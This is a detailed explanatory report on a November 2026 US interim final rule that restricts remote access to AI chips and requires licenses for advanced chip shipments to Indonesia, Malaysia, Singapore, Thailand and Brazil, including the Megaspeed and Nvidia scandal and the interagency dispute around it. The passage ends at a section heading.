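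On Friday, March 13, the website of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews important regulations before publication, showed that the department had withdrawn the draft. Bloomberg's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) notes that the website gave no other details. An administration official said the text had been a draft and discussions about it were preliminary. That understates how far it had come, since an agency normally sends a rule for this review when it has a text it would like to publish.

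Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* attributes the withdrawal to pushback from the American AI industry. This is plausible because the draft would have required government approval for Nvidia's sales to nearly every foreign customer, but no official has confirmed it. The November 2026 rule avoids such a broad requirement by limiting licensing to five countries and exempting companies headquartered in the US.

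### The remote-access draft

By late August 2026 the administration was working on a rule to curb China's remote access to rented AI chips. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reported that a small group of officials had taken up the issue in the preceding weeks. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the report, the rule would target access through Thailand and Singapore, and the Commerce Department might show it to trade groups as early as September.

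The earlier drafts would have required licenses based on where chips were going, which is how BIS had always handled shipments. A rule about renting chips was a new kind of control because it had to cover a service, and BIS had held since 2009 that computing services were outside its regulations. Tom's Hardware reported doubts about whether the Commerce Department had the authority to issue such a rule.

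The control BIS issued in November applies in every country. It is unclear whether the August draft covered only Thailand and Singapore or these were just the examples that came up. A rule confined to the two would have been easy to avoid, because a Chinese company could have moved its work to Malaysia, which had far more capacity under construction than Singapore. Any short list of countries would have the same weakness, because computing jobs are easier to move than servers.

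In the same rule, BIS also revived the July 2025 idea of requiring licenses for AI chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand, and added Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil. Brazil is the least expected of the five because none of the reported drafts had singled it out.

### What the press reported in November

In the second week of November 2026, news about Nvidia and Megaspeed put pressure on the Commerce Department to act. *South-east Asia could be the first to feel heat* (Garekar, 2026), published in the Straits Times on November 11, reported that American analysts expected stricter checks on chip purchases by data centers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, and tighter limits on renting to Chinese companies. They correctly predicted both main parts of the rule, apart from Brazil.

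The Information then reported that the department was finishing a rule that would "prevent" Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely through data centers in other countries. The rule BIS issued is less strict. It requires a license only when a data center supplies more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies from D:5 countries or Macau, and BIS may grant the license. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos for users of a shop or social network.

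The Wall Street Journal called the rule "proposed" in a report published on November 16, after the release. In the passage that Political Wire quoted, the Journal wrote one sentence earlier that the department had "issued" a rule.

The same passage correctly names all five countries but describes their license requirement as a measure against remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the requirement by citing the risk of diversion, and addresses remote access in a separate control.

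According to Morrison Foerster, companies had generally expected some of the changes but not others. The press had written mostly about data centers, so companies were most likely to have been surprised by the part about chip factories and the designs they may accept.

### When the rule came out and took effect

Different documents date the rule to November 15, 16 and 19. The Bureau of Industry and Security dated its press release Sunday, November 15, and stated in it that the bureau released the rule "today". The other evidence points to a release on Monday, November 16. The office that publishes the Federal Register, the government's official journal, made the text available for public inspection that day, and the rule's docket number begins with 261116. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) also reported that the bureau issued the rule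 on Monday. So did the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), a statement from the House committee that deals with China. The bureau may have prepared the press release on Sunday for publication the next morning.

The rule took effect on Thursday, November 19, when the Federal Register published it. Exporters had three days to read the new requirements before they had to follow them. Data centers that were already supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

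An interim final rule stays in force until BIS changes or withdraws it, regardless of the comments it receives. It has no expiry date, although CBS News calls the regulations temporary, a natural reading of "interim". The AI Diffusion Rule and the main chip controls of 2022 and 2023 were also interim final rules.

### Who wrote it

BIS describes the rule in the first sentence of its announcement as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies seldom credit their own regulations to others. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 makes the Commerce Department responsible for export controls, and the Defense, State and Energy departments usually help shape them. The Treasury's main tools against foreign companies are financial sanctions and investment screening. The National Security Council consists of the president's senior security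 and foreign policy advisers, with a staff that coordinates the departments, and it cannot issue regulations.

BIS therefore had to issue the rule, whoever wrote it. The rule's opening pages present it as the Commerce Department's own and list two BIS officials as public contacts. Wiley's client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), describes BIS as issuing the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the council but does not identify who wrote it.

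The statement came at the end of a week in which the dispute between Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became public. Caputo and Curi's *Scoop* (2026), published by Axios on November 11, cited unnamed sources in reporting that Lutnick had stalled curbs on Nvidia chip sales to China, although Trump had approved action three times. Reuters' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* (2026) summarized the Axios report the next day and described the stalled measures as a crackdown on companies suspected of diverting chips. Such measures would normally target particular companies, so the report is only indirect evidence about who was holding up a general rule on remote access.

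Bessent spoke publicly on November 13. *Bessent blames Commerce's Lutnick for not restricting Nvidia chip exports to China* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that he was frustrated with the Commerce Department's delay. *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026) quoted a television interview in which he was asked about Megaspeed, which several departments had wanted on the Entity List for months. Bessent answered that "Commerce has the pen", meaning that only Lutnick's department could act. Two days later, according to the date on its press release, the Commerce Department announced a rule that it said the Treasury had helped write.

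The White House probably took the drafting away from the Commerce Department, or at least let the Treasury and the council decide the rule's contents. It is less clear why the department announced this. It may have wanted to show who was responsible if the rule angered chip companies or Asian governments. The Treasury may equally have insisted on the credit. The Information had suggested that finishing the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics, but the department gave up much of that benefit by crediting others.

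BIS's own specialists probably helped write the rule. It amends ten separate parts of the export regulations, down to the technical classification of individual items, which would have been difficult without them. The rule also builds on ideas from drafts the Commerce Department had prepared before the dispute became public.

Under the rule, Commerce Secretary Lutnick can add countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS, part of his department, handles the license applications, and the Treasury has no special role. The Commerce Department will therefore decide how strict the rule is in practice, unless the White House steps in again.

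### The drafts compared

| Measure | Countries covered | What requires a license | Main exemptions | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Worldwide, in three tiers | Shipping advanced chips; exporting the weights of the largest unpublished models | Companies in allied countries; small orders; approved data center operators | BIS declined to enforce it in May 2025 and rescinded it in November 2026 |
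| Draft of July 2025 | Malaysia and Thailand | Shipping AI chips to either country | Some months' grace for companies from the US and friendly countries; manufacturing | Never issued; the idea returned in November 2026 |
| Draft of March 2026 | Worldwide | Virtually any shipment of AI chips, with more conditions for larger orders | Some small orders | Withdrawn on March 13, 2026 |
| Draft of August 2026 | Press reports named Thailand and Singapore | Supplying computing power remotely to Chinese companies | None reported | Became the remote-access control |
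| November 2026 rule: five-country license requirement | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Shipping advanced chips to any of the five | Companies headquartered in the US, if the exporter reports the shipment | In force since November 19, 2026 |
| November 2026 rule: remote-access control | Worldwide | Shipping chips to a data center known to supply more than 12 million TPP to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau | Commercial recommender systems | In force since November 19, 2026 |

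## What was the Nvidia scandal, and what did it change?

The scandal connected Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that US officials suspect of smuggling chips to China. On November 8, 2026, the New York Times reported that he had told Nvidia's board about a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, according to The Ringer's *I Spy With My Little AI* (2026). The woman was Alice Huang, a former head of Megaspeed, who is not related to him. Jensen Huang had resigned by November 12, and BIS released its new rule four days later. The allegations of spying and smuggling are unproven, and no criminal charges against Megaspeed had been reported by November 24.

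### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, then quickly bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced products, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, an October 2025 investigation based on trade records. Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia, Tom's Hardware reported. By November 2026, the reported total was $4.8 billion. Mills (2026) dates these purchases to between June 2024 and February 2026 in *Nvidia Probes Jensen Huang Over China Espionage Claims*.

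AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) gives a much larger figure, $13.3 billion, from internal company records that Reuters reviewed. (The headline is in Singapore dollars.) The records cover 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, including customer deposits, loans and data center leases, and some of the amounts overlap, so the figure is not the amount Megaspeed spent on chips. Reuters could not establish which of the deals went ahead.

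The records do give the size of individual orders. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest orders Speedmatrix placed with Aivres Systems, a server manufacturer in California. The chip counts below are estimates that assume eight chips per server and 72 per GB300 module, which fits the prices.

| Order | Price | Chips (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 249 GB300 modules | $804 million | 17,900 |
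| 2,362 H100 servers | $578 million | 18,900 |
| 2,248 H200 servers | $547 million | 18,000 |
| 1,088 H100 servers | $265 million | 8,700 |
| 818 H200 servers | $199 million | 6,500 |

That makes about 70,000 chips for $2.4 billion. At the same average price, the reported $4.8 billion would have bought about 140,000.

Aivres has ownership ties to Inspur, a large Chinese server maker that the US put on the Entity List in 2023. The New York Times had already reported that most of Megaspeed's chips came from the American branch of a sanctioned Chinese company. Nvidia told Reuters that it was completing a review of Aivres and did not plan to sell to it.

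### Who paid for the chips and who used them

Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, appears in the records more often than any other customer. In March 2025, Megaspeed recorded a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion from Apex for 615 computing systems and another of $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Each deposit comes to about $3.4 million per system. Megaspeed's own price for a GB300 module was about $3.2 million, so Alibaba seems to have paid roughly the full cost of the hardware in advance.

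Two of Alibaba's agreements also match orders that Megaspeed placed with Aivres. One is for 2,248 computing modules, the same number as the H200 servers in the table. The other adds 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). Nvidia rates a GB300 rack at 180 petaflops for 16-bit numbers, so 249 racks would supply exactly that. Megaspeed therefore probably bought much of this equipment to fill Alibaba's orders, although AsiaOne notes that the documents do not show who ultimately used the computing power.

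Public records support the financial link. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) reports that Speedmatrix pledged equipment and other assets to Apex in June 2024 as security for its obligations. The pledge was still active on November 11, 2026. Culper Research, an American investment firm, had alleged in May that Alibaba may have channeled billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's chips. Culper had bet that Nvidia's share price would fall and stood to profit if investors believed the allegation, but the records Reuters later reviewed are consistent with much of its account.

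None of this would necessarily have broken US law, because a customer could pay in advance without becoming Megaspeed's ultimate parent. If Speedmatrix had defaulted and Apex had taken the servers, that transfer would have needed a license because Apex's parent is Chinese. The New York Times cautioned that an arrangement like Megaspeed's could be illegal if Megaspeed was acting for a Chinese company. The advance payments and matching orders make that possibility harder for Megaspeed to dismiss.

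### What investigators suspect

US investigators have been examining two possible violations, according to Crypto News Navigator's summary of a Bloomberg report from December 2025. Megaspeed may have sent chips to China without a license, or it may be a Chinese company despite its registration in Singapore. If it is Chinese, it would have needed licenses for all its advanced chips, even if they all stayed in Malaysia.

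The suspicion of smuggling rests largely on chips that are unaccounted for. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the company's data centers, according to Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. Those chips could have gone to China, or they could have been in storage or at sites Nvidia did not visit. Mills reports that inspectors found sealed Nvidia equipment at Megaspeed's data center in Malaysia. The equipment might have been waiting to be shipped elsewhere or simply to be installed.

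Thairath reported that Nvidia has repeatedly said it found no evidence of diversion, and Nvidia has since said it located substantially all of Megaspeed's chips. The internal records do not show any hardware reaching China either. The report of Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang is more direct evidence that she had some connection to chips in China, but it does not establish that the chips came from Megaspeed.

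The US Commerce and Justice departments gave their own account of the investigation in a joint statement on November 17. According to the statement (Department of Justice, 2026), the Commerce Department opened the case in 2024 after its monitoring turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials jointly inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

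Megaspeed seems to have kept trying to buy Nvidia's chips after Nvidia decided to stop selling to it. It placed the order for 249 GB300 modules with Aivres in July 2025, a month after the "no sell" listing. A customer that Nvidia has cut off can therefore still order its chips through a server manufacturer.

Singapore has said less about the case. Its police confirmed in 2025 that they were looking into possible breaches of local law, without specifying which. On November 24, 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the investigations and discussions with the American authorities were continuing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). He added that Singapore did not want companies to use the country to get around US export controls.

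### The events at Nvidia

US intelligence officials believe that Alice Huang is a Chinese intelligence asset, according to a New York Times report cited in Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang says he was unfaithful as Nvidia opens Megaspeed inquiry* (2026). Reuters could not verify her alleged links to the Chinese government, and China has called the accusations groundless and a smear. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) reported on November 17 that the Justice Department had not determined whether she was an intelligence agent.

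The relationship matters for export controls if it affected Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed or its checks on what happened to the chips. Nvidia's board said on November 8 that independent directors would investigate with the help of outside lawyers. It added that it had no reason to believe anyone had compromised national security or Nvidia's secrets. Jensen Huang told employees he supported the investigation and would cooperate. The board hired Joon Kim, a former prosecutor, to conduct it, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia board hires ex-prosecutor Joon Kim to investigate Jensen Huang* (2026).

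AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid affair, national security concerns* (2026) reported Jensen Huang's resignation on November 12. Nvidia kept its investigation open after he left. Megaspeed told AP on November 15 that it complied with all applicable laws, including US export controls. It also said that Alice Huang had left on August 30, 2025 and no longer had any role there, and that it had hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation.

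Nvidia's board then changed its mind about Jensen Huang's resignation as chief executive. *Nvidia board rules out Jensen Huang's return* (Barua, 2026) reported that, around the time of the company's mid-November earnings call, the board's chair said the directors had unanimously accepted the resignation and did not intend to bring him back. The board also set up an oversight committee. But Huang returned as chief executive 11 days after resigning. President Trump had said on November 16 that he would not mind seeing him back. Huang's return does not settle the allegations about Megaspeed, and Nvidia says it is cooperating with congressional investigations.

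### The dispute over the Entity List

The scandal also drew attention to how the Commerce Department had handled Megaspeed. The New York Times reported on November 9 that the department had halted its investigation in 2025 and passed the case to the Justice Department. According to 黃's summary, Nvidia's general counsel had approached investigators beforehand and cited senior Commerce officials' agreement. Commerce officials replied that the department's leaders had not told investigators to share information with Nvidia and had not interfered.

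EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) gives a more ordinary explanation, that the Commerce Department paused at the Justice Department's request. Prosecutors often want other agencies to hold back while they build a criminal case. The joint statement of November 17, which says it corrects "inaccurate information" in the press, presents the handover as the next step after the inspection in Singapore. But it mentions no specific investigative step after June 2025, so it does little to show whether the case was moving or stalled.

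Treasury Secretary Bessent's complaint was about a separate decision. He said on November 13 that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative's office had all favored putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, but that the Commerce Department had prevented it, according to Reuters' *Bessent Blames Lutnick for Not Blacklisting Nvidia Partner Megaspeed* (2026).

A committee adds companies to the list by majority vote. The Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments always have a vote, and the Treasury has one where appropriate. The Trade Representative has no vote, but if the Treasury took part, the agencies that Bessent named would have had three of the five votes. But the Commerce Department chairs the committee and publishes its decisions, so it has ways to delay a listing that the others want.

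The department did not publicly explain the delay. In the joint statement, it defended its record in general terms, describing its work on Megaspeed under Secretary Lutnick as excellent and citing 17 people charged in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. The department may have waited to protect the criminal case, but that concern did not stop it from listing Megaspeed within days, while the case was still open.

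*Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) reported the listing on November 23. The listing covers seven companies, including Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex. Sending them any item subject to the EAR now requires a license, with a presumption of denial. The listing goes further than Nvidia's own "no sell" list because it also binds Aivres and every other supplier.

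BIS based the decision on a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. As Bot Mutiny points out, the agency did not say any diversion had occurred. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted controlled chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues to protect its rights. The listing does not cover Alibaba itself.

### Inquiries in Congress

Members of Congress are investigating Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Jensen Huang had agreed to appear, while the Senate wanted him on December 3 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia keeps its Jensen Huang probe open as Congress calls him in*). Washington has also asked Nvidia for documents about Megaspeed, and the company says it has responded.

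EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reported that Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has challenged the department's handling of restrictions on Megaspeed. Congress and state officials are asking whether Nvidia avoided the export rules, according to CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* (2026). Jensen Huang's reinstatement added to the scrutiny.

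The congressional inquiries could produce evidence that will not become public through the criminal case for a long time. Committees can ask when senior Commerce officials learned of the missing chips and what they discussed with Nvidia. Prosecutors need to answer those questions only if the answers bear on a crime.

### How far the affair caused the rule

The scandal did not give the administration the idea for a remote-access rule, because the administration was already working on one in August, before the scandal broke. Wiley called the rule "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Most of the text was probably ready too. Even counting from October 29, when a New York Post article cited by The Ringer linked the two Huangs, the administration would have had only 18 days before the release to write amendments to ten parts of the export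 regulations.

The scandal probably affected the timing of the rule. The Commerce Department had promised a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and let several drafts lapse. Detailed reports about Megaspeed's chips appeared in October and December 2025, but no rule followed. By November 2026 the scandal had come to involve the head of Nvidia and the Commerce Department's own conduct. Reuters reported that senior White House officials had discussed whether to push Lutnick out, although Trump said on November 16 that he had no plans to replace him. The department therefore had good reason to publish a rule that was nearly finished.

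Trump's trip to Asia could explain the release date even without the scandal. The administration released the rule as he was leaving for the region, where he was due to meet President Xi Jinping, and he has announced technology restrictions before such meetings. Both the trip and the scandal may have influenced the date, and no official has said which mattered more.

The scandal also weakened the rule's most powerful opponent. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that Nvidia and Jensen Huang had been key drivers of the argument for selling chips to China, and that the revelations called that argument into question. Nvidia had strongly opposed the AI Diffusion Rule, but it declined to comment on the new rule. Huang was a less effective advocate for chip sales to China in the week the rule came out, although the case for them does not depend on his private life.

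The evidence is strongest that the scandal affected who received credit for the rule. The Commerce Department credited the Treasury and the National Security Council three days after Bessent publicly blamed Commerce for inaction. Without the dispute over Megaspeed, Commerce would have had much less reason to mention the Treasury.

An effect on the rule's scope is harder to find. Megaspeed's business closely resembles what the remote-access control covers. Alibaba's agreement was for 44,820 petaflops, or about 717 million TPP, roughly 60 times the license threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires data centers and exporters to check whether customers have direct or indirect Chinese owners, and investigators want to know, among other things, whether Megaspeed does. But officials had known about the company since 2024, so they could have written both provisions with it in mind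 long before the scandal. The rule's summary does not mention Megaspeed, and the scandal does not obviously explain the inclusion of Brazil or the new restrictions on chip factories.

The Entity List decision is a clearer result of the scandal. Four agencies had wanted it for months, and the Commerce Department acted ten days after Bessent said so on television. Koren expected the rule to affect China much more than listing a single company would, because the rule applies to all suppliers and a Chinese customer can't avoid it by switching to another one.

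## Which chip shipments to the five countries now need a license?

Since November 19, 2026, anyone who ships an advanced chip to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil has needed a US license, unless the chip is for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. The same rule applies to anyone who transfers such a chip to a new owner or puts it to a new use within one of the five countries. The license is required regardless of what the buyer plans to do with the chip. For example, a supplier needs a license to sell a server with these chips to either a Malaysian hospital or a cloud company with many Chinese customers.

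The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release announcing the rule covers only remote access and omits the license requirement for shipments. But many sellers in the region will encounter that requirement first, because it applies to each shipment, while the remote-access control starts at 12 million TPP.

### What the requirement covers

The requirement applies to the chips and servers that BIS already controls for China, which are those under 3A090 and 4A090 and the servers whose classification numbers end in ".z". Nvidia's H100, H200 and Blackwell chips are well above the performance limits, as are AMD's competing data-center chips. Laptops, phones and ordinary web servers are not affected. Morrison Foerster says the requirement also covers related software and technology. An American company may therefore need a license to email the detailed design of an AI chip to an engineering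 firm in Penang.

A seller can work through the requirement in this order:

1. Check whether the item is an advanced chip, or a server that contains one. If it is neither, the requirement does not apply.
2. Check whether the item is going to one of the five countries, or changing hands or uses within one.
3. Find the recipient's headquarters and ultimate parent. If either is in a D:5 country or Macau, the seller needs a license under the older rule of 2023, whatever the destination.
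4. If the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, the seller can ship without a license but has to report the shipment.
5. In all other cases, apply for a license and wait for it before shipping.

A seller who needs no license under these steps still has to consider the remote-access control, which has no exclusion for American companies.

Small orders also need a license, now that the AI Diffusion Rule's allowance for them is gone. For example, a supplier needs a license to ship a single server with eight H100s to a Thai university, unless one of the older exceptions in the EAR applies.

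### The exclusion for American companies

According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the exclusion applies only if the "ultimate consignee" or the end user, or the ultimate parent of either, is headquartered in the United States. The ultimate consignee is the party abroad that finally receives the goods, as opposed to a freight company or distributor along the way. The seller's nationality doesn't matter, so Nvidia and Supermicro need a license to supply a Malaysian company, just as a Taiwanese manufacturer does.

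Companies from allied countries do not qualify either. If a Japanese or Dutch cloud company wants to install advanced chips at its own site in Singapore, its supplier has to apply for a license. The July 2025 draft would have treated such companies better, at least for some months, and the AI Diffusion Rule offered them a way to build in many countries under one approval. The new rule gives American cloud companies an advantage in the region over all foreign competitors, including those from countries that the United States trusts with the same chips on their own territory.

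A company qualifies if it has its own headquarters in the United States, even if its ultimate parent is elsewhere. Read literally, that would let a Malaysian group buy chips for Johor through an American subsidiary, provided BIS accepted that the subsidiary really had its headquarters in the United States. A Chinese group could not do the same, because the 2023 requirement for companies with a Chinese ultimate parent would still apply.

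A Malaysian operator that buys servers and rents all of them to an American company is harder to classify. The operator receives the hardware, but the American tenant could argue that it is the end user. BIS has generally not regarded a cloud customer as the recipient of the chips it rents, which suggests that the supplier should apply for a license. Companies could raise this in the public comments.

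Whoever uses the exclusion has to report to BIS. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the American companies receiving the chips must report monthly, whereas Morrison Foerster assigns the duty to whoever exports, reexports or transfers them. These are the same company when an American company ships its own servers, but a Taiwanese manufacturer that delivers directly to an American company's site should assume that it has to file. The reports give BIS a regular record, which it previously lacked, of how many advanced chips go to American companies in each of the five countries, but do not let it stop a shipment beforehand.

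### Applications, and goods already on the way

BIS promises case-by-case review for the remote-access control, but its list of the rule's main changes names no such standard for the five countries. The procedure is the usual one under a 1995 executive order. BIS and the departments it consults should settle an application, or send their disagreement to the president, within 90 days, not counting time BIS has to wait for more information from the applicant. A delay of several months can matter almost as much as a refusal for a data center with a contract to open on a fixed date.

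The US has applied this kind of license requirement to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates since late 2023. According to *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* (Dent, 2026), President Trump announced in May 2025 that both countries could buy advanced American chips, and the most advanced ones are now arriving. The requirement let Washington decide when the chips came, which companies got them and on what terms, and it will probably work in a similar way in Malaysia and Singapore.

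Exporters had little time to prepare. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from Wiley, mentions a 90-day compliance period, but that period is for data centers already serving Chinese customers. Shipments get only a 30-day clause for goods that were on the way when the rule took effect, and Morrison Foerster describes even this as conditional. In earlier rules, BIS normally required the goods to be aboard a ship, plane or truck on the effective date and the seller to have an actual order for them. Servers waiting in a Taiwanese warehouse on November 19 would not meet that test, even if the customer had paid for them. If BIS counts the 30 days from the effective date, they end on December 19, 2026.

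### Four cases

If an American cloud company builds its own data center in Johor and has servers delivered there from Taiwan, the shipment is controlled because the foreign direct product rule brings Taiwanese-made chips under US law. But the shipment doesn't need a license, because the company is headquartered in the United States, as long as the monthly report is filed. This holds even if the company leases the building from a Malaysian landlord, provided it keeps the servers itself. If it later replaces the servers and sells the old ones to a Malaysian dealer, that sale needs a license, because the dealer is now the recipient and the exclusion for US-headquartered companies no longer applies.

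Before November 18, a supplier could ship AI servers to a Malaysian-owned data center operator without a license; now it needs one for every delivery. The requirement applies whether the servers come from California, Taiwan or a distributor in Singapore. It covers only shipments and transfers, so the operator can keep servers installed before the rule took effect. If the operator plans to rent a large cluster to a Chinese company, its supplier must also satisfy the remote-access control, and BIS will examine the operator's customers as closely as the operator itself.

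AI chip shipments to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group still need a license, as they have since 2023, because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is Chinese. Some sellers seem to have doubted this while BIS was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, which had rewritten the older requirement. In May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that the older license requirements were still in place, including the one for companies headquartered in D:5 countries, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese companies may have bought Blackwell chips without licenses before that reminder, and that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap. The November 2026 rule puts the older requirement back into the printed regulations, so sellers can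 no longer claim to be confused about it. Apex, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, faces further restrictions because it is also on the Entity List.

In the last case, a Thai company sells a used server with eight H100s to another Thai company in Bangkok. The seller needs a US license because the sale is an in-country transfer, even though the server stays in the city and neither company has ever dealt with an American supplier. The seller bought the server in 2024, when no license was necessary, but the requirement applies to the new sale. If the buyer were the Thai subsidiary of an American company, the seller would not need a license but would have to send BIS a report.

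Of these situations, the Thai resale is the least familiar to the people involved, and the one where they are most likely to break the rule by accident. It resembles the handovers alleged in the Supermicro case. Under the new rule, the supplier in that case would have needed a license for the first delivery, and anyone who then passed the servers on within the region would have needed another.

### Why these five countries

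The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives one reason for all five countries, which is that they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Elsewhere in its introduction, it uses the stronger word "unacceptable" for the same risk. Neither phrase refers to remote access, and a country can have many Chinese cloud customers without any of its chips being diverted.

Criminal cases and trade figures provide considerable public evidence against companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, though many of the allegations remain unproven. Indonesia has appeared less in the prosecutions, but SemiAnalysis found that the servers shipped from there to China were far too expensive to be ordinary ones. Indonesia would also have been the obvious next place for smugglers to go if BIS had named only its three neighbors.

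Brazil's place on the list is harder to explain. The largest smuggling cases made public so far run through Southeast Asia, and the shipments that C4ADS traced went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. If past smuggling had been the only test, India would have been a more likely choice than Brazil. The government was more likely thinking about the future. Brazil has a large supply of renewable power and ambitious plans for data centers, and TikTok announced in December 2025 that it would invest more than 200 billion reais in one in the state of Ceará. Chinese companies that lose access in Southeast Asia could turn to Brazil. But that would be a reason to worry more about remote access than about diversion, and the rule already covers remote access in every country. Politics may also have played a part, since Washington and Brasília have been quarreling over tariffs since 2025, but there is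 no direct evidence of it.

The five-country license requirement does not cover all of Southeast Asia by itself. Some of the neighbors were already subject to a license requirement through their country group, under the 2023 list that the new rule restores:

| Country | License for advanced chips? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | Yes, since November 19, 2026 | Named in the rule; American companies excluded |
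| Laos | Yes | Country Group D:1 |
| Cambodia | Yes | Country Group D:1 |
| Myanmar | Yes | Country Groups D:1 and D:5 |
| Vietnam | Yes, as long as it is in D:1 | Not named in the rule |
| Brunei, Philippines, Timor-Leste | No, unless the recipient or the use requires one | In none of the three groups |

Myanmar is in D:5, the group of countries under a US arms embargo, so a company with its headquarters there needs a license wherever it receives the chips, as a Chinese company does. BIS added Cambodia to D:5 in 2021. Washington agreed in October 2025 to lift that embargo, but Cambodia's listing in D:1 is enough to require a license. Vietnam's status is the most likely to change. Its government said in February 2026 that President Trump had promised to take it off the restricted lists. If Vietnam were removed from D:1, its license requirement would end, because BIS did not include it among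 the five countries. Vietnam would then be easier to supply than Singapore, although it was one of the routes that C4ADS documented.

The exclusion for American companies applies only to the five-country license requirement, so an American cloud company can fill a data center in Johor without a license but needs one for its own site in Laos or Abu Dhabi. Dent criticizes the rule, arguing that the Gulf remains exposed because its data center companies have extensive ties with China, and gives the example of G42, an Emirati group that says it has cut its links with Chinese technology companies. The Gulf states are not on the five-country list, but they are in D:4, so every shipment to them already needs a license. Dent is concerned with what happens after BIS grants a license, when somebody has to verify who is using the chips.

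### Adding countries, and the threat to those that tolerate evasion

The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, but does not need their agreement. If brokers try to get around the list by ordering servers through the Philippines, for example, the Secretary can add that country without designing a new control.

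BIS also warns governments directly. It will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule, and it lists what it may do about them:

- restrict imports from the country;
- impose new license requirements on its purchases of advanced chips;
- downgrade its status in the US export control system;
- put the people and companies involved on the Entity List, or temporarily prohibit exports to them.

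BIS already takes measures against individual companies. It can suspend a company's access to American goods for up to 180 days at a time, and it listed Megaspeed a week after releasing the rule. Measures against a whole country would have much broader effects. For instance, moving Malaysia into a more restrictive country group would require licenses for many goods unrelated to AI and remove exceptions that its factories rely on.

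Import restrictions differ from the other items on the list because the EAR cover exports, not imports. Under a separate law, the Commerce Department can investigate whether imports threaten national security, but the president decides whether to restrict them. The threat of import restrictions could still matter to Malaysia, which by a commonly quoted estimate packages and tests about 13% of the world's chips and sells many of them to American customers.

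BIS refers to countries that "tolerate" evasion. A government that knows of a smuggling network and does nothing would plainly qualify. It is less clear whether a government would qualify if it lacked the inspectors to find the network, or if its own law did not forbid what the smugglers were doing. BIS says it will "consider" these consequences, so it has not bound itself to act in any of these cases. Singapore quickly said that it does not condone such conduct and was reviewing the details with US authorities (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

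### Chip designers, foundries and packaging plants

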